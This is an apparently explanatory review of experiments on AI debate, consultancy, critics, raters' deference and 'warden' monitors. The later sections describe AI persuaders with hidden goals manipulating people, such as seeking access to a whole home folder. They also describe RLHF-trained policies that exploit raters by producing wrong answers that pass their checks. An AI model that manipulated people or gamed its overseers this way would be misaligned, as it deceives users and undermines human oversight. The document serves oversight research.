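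Debate works only if honest debaters have an advantage. Irving and colleagues, who proposed it, assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make defending the truth a debater's best strategy. This assumption could fail if the judge can't follow the refutation, or if neither debater can find the false step in an obfuscated argument. Because it depends on what judges can recognize, only experiments can show how often it holds for people.

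### Short debates that did not help

Two early experiments found no benefit. One, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the texts. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each using at most 500 characters and one to three excerpts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

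The judges were 194 crowd workers who could look at the story but had only 90 seconds per question, too little time to read it. With the story alone, they chose the right answer 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong one. Adding the excerpts raised this to between 72% and 74%. Adding the arguments as well gave 68% to 72%, no improvement over the excerpts alone. Of 91 workers surveyed afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

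Debate may be useful because each side can respond to the other, which these arguments could not do. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had ten writers rebut the existing arguments. The study also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 in a pilot, and gave them five minutes. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also read an argument for each side, and 72.2% when they read the rebuttals too. None of these differences was statistically significant.

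Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small benefit, and these judges were already right three-quarters of the time, so they had less room to improve. But much like raters, they had the material in front of them and too little time to study it, and reading two arguments used up some of that time.

### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story and depended on the debaters, who could. They could show her short quotations, which the software highlighted so that she knew they were genuine. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

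For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer and the judge asked questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The consultant had twice as much space as each debater, so the judge read about as much per round in either set-up. She decided when to stop, and her score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability she gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times she asked for another round. Moving from 80% to 90% on the right answer was worth 0.17, so another round paid off if it could do that.

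Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the truthful debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, while in 52% of those in consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilled debaters should miss less and more skilled consultants should obscure more, so Michael and colleagues expected debate's lead to grow as advisers improve. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy, which fits that expectation if GPT-4 argued less skillfully than the humans.

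The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team, and the consultancies began in June 2023, four months after the debates. Extra practice would probably have helped the judges in consultancies, though, so it is unlikely to explain why debate did better.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the comparison with language models as advisers. Each adviser wrote three arguments, of up to 150 words each in a debate between two advisers and 300 in a consultancy with one, so a judge read at most 900 words either way. A tool checked every quotation against the story. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The researchers also used language models as judges.

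| What the judge had to go on | People's accuracy | Language model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed advisers | 88% | 76% |

Human judges gained 18 points over guessing with one unreliable adviser, and another 10 when a rival was added. This split is rough because the 60% baseline for guessing comes from a separate set of questions. Even an adviser defending the wrong answer has to show the judge genuine quotations, and the judge can learn from them.

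The mistakes again had different causes in the two settings. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge failed to get the crucial evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. She could ask for it, but if the consultant offered none, she couldn't tell whether any existed. In debates, the most common problem was that the truthful debater chose poor quotations, which happened in 67% of the wrong verdicts.

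### More persuasive advisers

Training makes a policy more persuasive, so raters' accuracy with today's advisers matters less than how that accuracy changes as advisers become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues simulated this increase with best-of-N selection, using a second model to pick the most persuasive of up to 32 versions of each argument. The second model had not seen the story and had no gold labels, so it selected for persuasiveness whether or not the answer was right. Some advisers also revised their arguments after reading critiques.

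Twenty debaters, built from four language models, then argued against each other in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers rated them by the Elo system, which comes from chess. A debater with rating $E_1$ should beat one with rating $E_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

Each debater got one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. The difference between the two measures the advantage of arguing for the right answer. When two copies of the same model debate, a difference of zero means they are equally likely to win, and a difference of 200 points means the copy with the right answer wins 76% of the time.

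The debaters did better when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive models. But with single consultants, selection helped those with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

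Part of that fall is a matter of arithmetic. Let $a_T$ be the share of truthful consultants the judge believes and $a_F$ the share of lying ones. If half the consultants are lying, then

$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac12(a_T+a_F), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \tfrac12(1+a_T-a_F).$$

If a consultant wins 80% of the time, the judge can be right at most 70% of the time, and only if the judge believes every truthful consultant and 60% of the liars. If the consultant always wins, the judge is right half the time. Debate has no such limit, because one debater's win is the other's loss, so two equally skilled debaters each win half their debates however persuasive they become.

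The arithmetic does not explain why accuracy rose in debates. Accuracy rises there only if extra skill helps the truthful side more, so this result directly supports the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The trend was similar with two other language models as judges, though less clear when the judge was not the model that selected the arguments.

There is much less evidence about people. In a study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with the strongest one, as the premise predicts. But their accuracy was almost the same with both weaker debaters, although the Elo gap between those two was larger than the gap between the strongest and second strongest. The researchers concluded that what persuades people differs from what persuades language models.

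The truthful side may also have had an advantage because these models had already learned to be honest through RLHF. When the researchers assigned them a wrong answer, they often conceded. The researchers reduced this with better prompts and more plausible wrong answers, but some reluctance to lie may have remained. Training a model only to win could remove that reluctance. However, the human debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues had not been trained to be honest, and their judges still chose the right answer 84% of the time.

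### Evidence the judge cannot get elsewhere

In the successful experiments, the advisers had read a text that the judge could not see, and they could show her genuine quotations from it. Khan and colleagues found that a language-model judge was less accurate with only the arguments than with both arguments and quotations, and most accurate with only the quotations. Without genuine quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Four-fifths of the human judges who filled in a feedback form said they relied mostly on the quotations.

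Parrish and colleagues had also found that excerpts helped and arguments did not. A rival adviser may help mainly by showing the judge what the first adviser left out. This would work well when the rater is judging a program she can run, since the rival can name an input for her to try. It would work less well for a forecast or a legal opinion, where the two sides may not agree on what counts as evidence.

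*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. On tasks where no text was withheld from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Debate still beat consultancy, so consultancy may be a poor standard of comparison.

Consultancy's accuracy depends on how often the consultant lies, which in these experiments is half the time. Suppose a judge believes 92% of truthful consultants and 36% of lying ones. She is right 78% of the time if half the consultants lie, and 89% if only one in ten does, which is slightly above the 88% that people reached in debates. Consultancy could therefore match debate in practice if the adviser is usually right. But Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, and the worst case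 is the right one to study when judging incentives. In this example, a lie succeeds 36% of the time when nobody opposes it, compared with 12% in a debate that judges get right 88% of the time.

Another reason is that a judge in a consultancy hears only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also tested double consultancy, where the judge reads arguments for both answers from two advisers who never see each other's arguments. With a language model as judge, this closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so most of the benefit of debate in that experiment came from hearing both sides rather than from the advisers' replies to each other. However, the judge became more accurate as the advisers became more skilled in debate, but not in double consultancy.

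In all these experiments the researchers told the advisers which answer to defend. In open consultancy the adviser chooses the answer, as a deployed model does, so the judge can score well just by deferring. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge followed the adviser's choice less often in open debate, where a second adviser argues against it, than in open consultancy. They warn that training on a weak judge's verdicts from consultancies could amplify the adviser's mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

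### Judges with opinions of their own

Raters often have opinions about the claims they judge, whereas few people have an opinion about a science-fiction story they haven't read. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI debate aids assessment of controversial claims*, compared people with mainstream and skeptical beliefs and found that debate helped judges more than consultancy did. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a similar design but had each participant judge only one claim, so that one debate could not influence their judgment of another.

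The 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. All participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or saw one copy argue for a single statement, and chose again. Two of the debate groups later discussed the question with other people or with AI models, but the table shows their answers before that discussion. The numbers of people are calculated from the reported percentages.

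| What people read | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 80 | 51% | 49% |
| A debate | 92 | 41% | 58% |
| A debate (group discussion later) | 127 | 52% | 63% |
| A debate (discussion with two AI models later) | 105 | 50% | 54% |

Carro and colleagues emphasize the second row, where the improvement was statistically significant. But that group started well below 50%, so its accuracy would also have risen towards 50% if people had just become unsure and guessed. The three debate groups combined are a better comparison because they started at 48%, close to the consultancy group. Their accuracy rose to 59%, while the consultancy group's fell slightly, even though consultancy made people more confident. The final difference of 10 points favors debate but is not conclusive, because with only 80 people in the consultancy group it is about 1.6 standard errors.

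The 59% accuracy is far below the 88% in the story experiment. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that these debaters had no text to quote from, so people had to decide between two unsupported accounts.

Language models gained less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. The researchers acknowledge that following an instruction to believe something is not the same as believing it. Still, the result is a reason not to use model judges in place of people with mistaken opinions.

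### The persuasiveness of a single adviser

The advisers in these experiments had to be brief. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive a single AI can be without such limits. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

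The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI increased their donations more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

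The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across the groups, the number of claims was closely related to how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were accurate. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (correlation 0.05).

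The figures don't measure how often an AI could get a wrong program approved, because these people were not trying to check an answer and changing one's mind about a policy isn't necessarily a mistake. They do suggest that people who are not checking will accept false claims roughly as readily as true ones. Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, but that would not protect training, which uses a rater's verdict immediately.

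The results also suggest that consultancy experiments underestimate how persuasive a single adviser can be. In a typical six-turn conversation, the AI wrote about 1,760 words, nearly twice the limit for a whole transcript in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Limiting length is an easy precaution, but it also leaves less room for true claims. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test an opposing adviser, so we don't know whether one could correct dozens of claims or would only add more for people to sort through.

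### A critic that nobody answers

A rater who sees an answer with a critique reads one text in favor of the answer and one against it, as in a debate. However, the policy wrote its answer before it could see the objection, and nobody replies to the critic.

When the answer is wrong, the lack of a reply to the critic does little harm, because the critic can show the rater the evidence that the policy left out, as a truthful opponent would in a debate. When the answer is sound and the critic objects anyway, the critic is more like a consultant defending a false claim, and nobody else has a reason to point out the line of code that refutes it. A lone critic should therefore limit the overselling of wrong answers about as much as debate does, but leave as much room for underselling sound ones as consultancy does. If the results for consultants carry over, making critics more persuasive would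 lead raters to reject more sound answers. This is an inference from the experiments on advisers, none of which tested it on critics.

A critic may also have an advantage because it always speaks second. An earlier experiment had suggested that judges can favor the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously.

Developers can also let the critic report that it found no flaw. The critic then chooses which side to take, as the adviser does in open consultancy. This option reduces false objections from an honest and capable critic, but not from one that gains by objecting.

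The second experiment by Parrish and colleagues is the closest human test of an unanswered critique. Writers rebutted existing arguments, nobody replied to the rebuttals, and reading them did not make the judges more accurate. But the judges read a rebuttal of each side, while a rater given a critique reads only the case against the answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a setup closer to the rater's situation, but with language models as judges. The judge saw a problem and a proposed answer, and in the debate condition it also saw a critic's argument. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it made no difference on code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage.

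Developers could turn a critique into a debate by letting the policy reply. In the file-opening example, the policy could explain why the invented complaint about `/safedir/../private` is wrong, and the rater could run the program to check. The reply would take some of her ten minutes, and it would give a policy with a wrong answer another chance to persuade her. With today's advisers, the critique alone probably provides most of the benefit, judging by the results for double consultancy. A reply may become more valuable as critics grow more persuasive, since the judge's accuracy rose with the advisers' skill only when each side could answer the other.

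## How much raters defer, and which kinds of help change it

A critic's objection or a rival adviser's reply can help raters only if they are willing to change their minds. Raters often expect the model to be right before they start, because someone has told them it usually is or because they have seen it do well on other tasks. That expectation affects how they read everything else, including material meant to help them find mistakes.

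Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. For example, a rater with automation bias approves a program without testing it, while a rater with confirmation bias tests it on inputs it will probably handle and counts each success in its favor.

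Some trust is reasonable. If 75% of a model's answers are right, a rater should start 75% confident in each one. Suppose every answer comes with an explanation, and 95% of the explanation's claims are true when the answer is right and 85% are when it is wrong. If the rater checks three claims and all are true, her confidence should rise only to 81%, because explanations of wrong answers also consist mostly of true claims. If the first claim she checks is false, her confidence should fall to 50%. A rater who treats every true claim as strong support and dismisses a false one as a minor mistake will grow more confident the longer she checks, whether or not the answer is right.

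### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer questions about law, medicine and Lojban before and after talking to a language model. The researchers suggested ways to question the model, such as asking about specific facts, or clearing the conversation and asking again to see whether the answer changed.

The model's original answer was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all. After the conversation, people gave the right answer to 72 of these (38%). We can calculate from the overall results that they gave the right answer to about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly. They corrected 72 of the model's mistakes but added about 100 of their own, which made them less accurate than the model.

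Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 cases, the model's replies supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it earlier. Another 12 had other explanations, such as a wrongly entered answer or a lucky guess. In the other 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's claims or worked out the answer from information in its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose false claims are consistent.

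Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people at the task, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone.

Before the conversation, half of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment read an argument for each answer, as in a very short debate. These arguments made them less inclined to follow the model. Judging by the average changes, someone who began undecided would have ended up 74% confident in the model's answer with the arguments and 83% confident without them. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but there was no significant overall benefit.

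When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often. Developers most need help to work in these cases, because following the model means approving a wrong answer. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit with language models as judges, but those judges also became less accurate when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues did not find that drop in accuracy in people.

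The arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (lower is better). Both groups were right at about the same rate, but people who had not read the arguments were more confident in a model that was usually right. With a less reliable model, the same confidence would have hurt their score.

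### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

These participants spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. Recchia and colleagues gave the 106 freelancers in their second experiment much more opportunity to check. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They stated a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then revised the probability twice, once before their research and once after. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

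The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. The same was true of those who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the explanation.

Another possibility is that some questions GPT-4 got wrong were also hard to research, so that even an unbiased person would have found misleading evidence. We could separate the two explanations by looking at people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, but there were only ten of them. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but their individual scores varied much more. Two did better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than almost all of the 106. Ten people are too few to settle the question, but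 we would expect less variation among people who saw GPT-4's answers if many of them simply adopted those answers.

About half of the 106 also received a list from GPT-4 of points to research. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, the list included looking up the exact meanings of the two candidate words. A critic could help in the same way, by telling the rater what to check without saying what she will find.

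The lists did not help people, who were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without. People who saw the lists were no more skeptical of GPT-4's wrong answers, but they moved less towards its right ones. The lists may have been poor, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the lists, so it may have been bad at suggesting checks that would expose its own mistakes.

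### A simpler explanation for an earlier success

An earlier experiment, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), was more encouraging. People answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an imperfect AI assistant, which they could ask to argue for or against an answer or to criticize its own replies. The researchers warned participants that the assistant was reluctant to contradict itself, so they might want to reset it several times. People with the assistant did better than people alone or the model alone, and the researchers suggested that cross-examining it had contributed.

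Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed these conversations and found that more questioning was associated with lower accuracy on MMLU, a set of factual questions from many academic subjects. People who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who reset the conversation were also less likely to be right. The researchers found no such relationship on questions about stories.

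They suggest that people may have answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, getting about 55 right. The assistant is right 65% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers 40 herself and defers on 60, she gets $40 + 0.65 \times 60 = 79$ right. That beats both her score alone and the assistant's, though she caught no mistakes on questions she couldn't already answer. Her advantage over the assistant disappears once the assistant also gets those 40 questions right.

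The number of turns in a conversation can't show whether people used cross-examination. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if cross-examination helps. The reanalysis therefore weakens the evidence that cross-examination worked, but does not show that it failed.

### Evidence without a verdict

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues gives the clearest evidence about which parts of an AI's help lead people to defer, because different groups saw different parts of the same output. The table shows each group's accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. The 45% figure is calculated from that group's other results.

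| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Jain and colleagues also give the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but only 67.3% fits the other two columns. Quoted evidence therefore probably raised accuracy by about six points, rather than the four that 69.3% would imply.

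When the AI was wrong, raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also did significantly worse than unassisted raters. The drops were not significant for raters who saw the verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict, but the largest of these was almost as big as the drop for a verdict with a confidence score. The data therefore don't show that a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, is harmless.

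Raters deferred to the AI despite general warnings. The AI's output appeared with a warning that it could be misleading, the verdict carried a note that it could be incorrect, and the instructions asked raters to be critical of the AI. Every assisted group received warnings, so we can't tell whether raters would have deferred even more without them.

Paying raters for accuracy did not stop them from deferring to the AI either. In a related test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences where the AI was wrong. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus.

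Another group saw two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts. They were 64.9% accurate, and they did about as well as unassisted raters both when the AI's preferred verdict was right and when it was wrong. They may have just ignored the fact-checks, which gave them twice as much to read as any other group. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the risk that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer and a persuasive explanation will always defer. Showing only evidence leaves the conclusion to the rater. A critic of computer programs could similarly give the rater an input and the program's output, and let her decide whether the output is wrong.

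Quoted evidence may help raters less when the critic can gain by misleading them. In the experiment, software checked that every quotation came word for word from a search result, and people had written the examples from which the AI learned to select evidence. A critic rewarded for changing raters' verdicts might choose genuine quotations that give a false impression.

In the last round, seeing the AI's full output lowered the practiced raters' accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. People lose more accuracy by following a weaker adviser when they are better at judging for themselves.

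### Suggested answers on safety tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up on tasks closer to AI supervision, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and combined three people's answers to each question by vote.

They tested two kinds of help, both designed to keep people from simply following the AI:

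- **Candidate answers.** The AI model Sonnet gave up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in them.
- **Divided tasks.** A Gemini model split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers where it was confident, and left the others to the rater.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with divided tasks. But people corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with divided tasks. On questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with divided tasks.

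The results for AI agents' plans show false acceptance more directly. Without help, people missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans. They missed about 19% with candidate answers and about 15% with divided tasks. They also became more accurate on safe plans, which suggests that the help made them more lenient.

Seeing alternative answers rarely led people to the right one. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one 11% of the time on a dataset about deception and 16% on one about values. Dividing tasks into smaller questions often left people with little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini suggested answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

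Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the differences, but the pattern matches the one in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

### Private warnings about manipulation

A separate model could instead warn people when an AI seems to be manipulating them. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens*, a preregistered study of 120 people. Each person made four decisions, each after talking to an AI. The AI was honest in two of the conversations and had a hidden goal in the other two.

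For half of the design, the researchers added a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation but could not see the persuader's private reasoning. After each of the persuader's messages, the warden either sent the person a short private note or sent nothing. It could not block or change any messages. The persuader was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

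Persuaders achieved their hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Some people would have made the same choice without any persuasion, so the 65.4% does not measure the persuader's influence alone. The effect of the warden varied by decision:

| Decision | What the persuader wanted | Fall in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
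| Setting up a website | Access to the person's entire home folder | 39 points |
| Choosing a plan to present to a board | The bolder plan, despite its likely lower payoff | 38 points |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points, not significant |

When the persuader asked for access to the whole home folder, the warden pointed out that this would expose all of the person's files and that a website project did not need it. In the hiring conversations, the warden was worse at distinguishing manipulation from ordinary discussion. It once warned someone that an honest assistant was raising doubts about a candidate to change the person's mind.

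With a warden, honest assistants were 8.6 percentage points less successful on average. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated honest advice to maximize expected returns as manipulation, which reinforced some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome. Not all of the lost success was harmful. People who became reluctant to share a folder usually offered individual files instead, and people with an honest assistant chose better plans for the board if they also had a warden.

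The warden seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them more doubtful. If honest assistants succeeded 90% of the time without it, the warden would have raised people's ability to tell the two apart from a $d'$ of 0.89 to 1.41. That ability would have risen at any starting rate below about 98%. This calculation pools very different decisions, so it is only a rough guide.

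Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations with language models in place of the people. When the warden could only report a level of risk without explaining it, the persuaders' success rate was 23 points higher than when the warden sent full messages. This fits the earlier evidence that specific tips about misleading images work better than general ones. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so we don't know whether explanations matter as much to a human rater.

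These participants were users making decisions, not raters producing a reward, and the researchers had not trained the persuader against the warden. Many of the warnings were also about tactics that develop over a conversation, such as guilt or mounting pressure. A rater judging a single answer may see only a calm explanation with one false step. To warn her about that, the warden would have to find the false step, as a critic does.

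### Choosing which errors to reduce

A rater can go wrong by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. When the advice is to approve an answer, the first error is a false acceptance and the second is a false rejection. But following a mistaken objection means rejecting a sound answer, which is a false rejection. The fact-checking results combine mistaken objections with mistaken approvals, so they don't show whether the AI's verdict made raters too harsh or too lenient.

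| Help | Following bad advice | Rejecting good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both answers | Less often, in an unplanned comparison | No clear change |
| A list of points to research | No clear change | No clear change, but less confidence in right answers |
| Quoted evidence | No clear change | Less often |
| Evidence, reasoning and a verdict | More often | Less often |
| Candidate answers or divided tasks | More often | Less often |
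| Private warnings | Less often | More often |

The kind of help that makes raters most accurate depends on how often the AI is right. In the fact-checking figures, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence raises accuracy by about 7 points when the AI is right and lowers it by about 19 when it is wrong. Adding them therefore improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. On the hard sentences it was right 60.5% of the time, so showing the evidence alone was better.

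Warnings are most useful when manipulation is common. In the warden study, they prevented 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with a persuader but reduced honest assistants' successes by 8.6 per 100. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, warnings reduce the total number of mistakes only when more than about 20% of conversations involve a persuader. Developers might still want them when manipulation is rarer, because approving a manipulative answer in training makes similar answers more likely later.

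## Training a model against raters who have AI help

When developers train a policy on verdicts from raters assisted by an AI critic, the policy learns to write fewer answers with flaws that the critic points out. An answer with a flaw that both the critic and the rater miss gets about the same reward as a sound one, so training makes such answers more common.

### How training changes the errors that remain

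The RLHF objective, which weighs approval against drift from the starting model, has a known solution. If training fully succeeded, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An answer's share therefore grows exponentially with its approval rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, if 75% of raters approve one answer and 25% approve another, training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's share to the second's by about 148.

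The critic described earlier misses the real flaw in one wrong answer out of ten. Its help lowers raters' approval of the other nine from 60% to 25% but raises their approval of the tenth to 75%. Raters approve 90% of right answers with or without its help. We assume that 40% of the policy's answers are right before training and that the reward model predicts approval perfectly.

| | Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers approved |
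|---|---|---|
| Before training, rater alone | 60% | 60% |
| Before training, with the critic | 60% | 30% |
| After training on unassisted verdicts | 7% | 60% |
| After training on assisted verdicts | 3% | 72% |

Training with the critic leaves about half as many wrong answers as training without it. But the critic mishandles 94% of the wrong answers that remain, compared with 10% before training, so raters now approve most of them. When the policy can't solve a problem at all, its answers all stay wrong, and training only makes raters more likely to approve them.

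The example favors unassisted raters because it assumes they are equally likely to miss every flaw. In practice, they also miss some kinds of flaws more often than others, and training can exploit this.

### Policies trained to please raters without help

Wen and colleagues measured how much RLHF leads a model to exploit raters who have no AI help. In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a solution to a problem from APPS, a set of algorithmic exercises, and could run their own tests. Raters judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

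During training, the researchers used automatic rewards instead of human verdicts. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's results correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one rater's verdicts did with another's.

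| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | All verdicts mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's headline increases in false acceptance, 24.1% and 18.3%, are in percentage points. Both are relative increases of about 60%. Approval of all answers, right and wrong, rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed.

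With the reward model made for the story task, RLHF raised raters' approval rate by 6.0 points and their error rate by 15.6 points. If half the answers were right both before and after training, their approval rate for right answers must have fallen by about 10 points. RLHF therefore made raters worse at judging both right and wrong answers in that setting. In the other two settings, approval of right answers hardly changed.

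Raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before it. They used the full three minutes on stories both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of raters in each setting, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

RLHF removed the errors that raters knew how to find but left others. Raters often began by looking for code that would fail at the edges of a list. The policy often made such errors before RLHF. Afterwards it seldom did, and its wrong programs passed the three to five tests that raters wrote.

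As a control, the researchers trained models with correctness as the reward and had raters judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the stories, this was partly because the model's unconvincing explanations left raters unsure. On programs, raters' confidence matched actual correctness better. So the harm seems to come much more from rewards that depart from correctness than from reinforcement learning itself.

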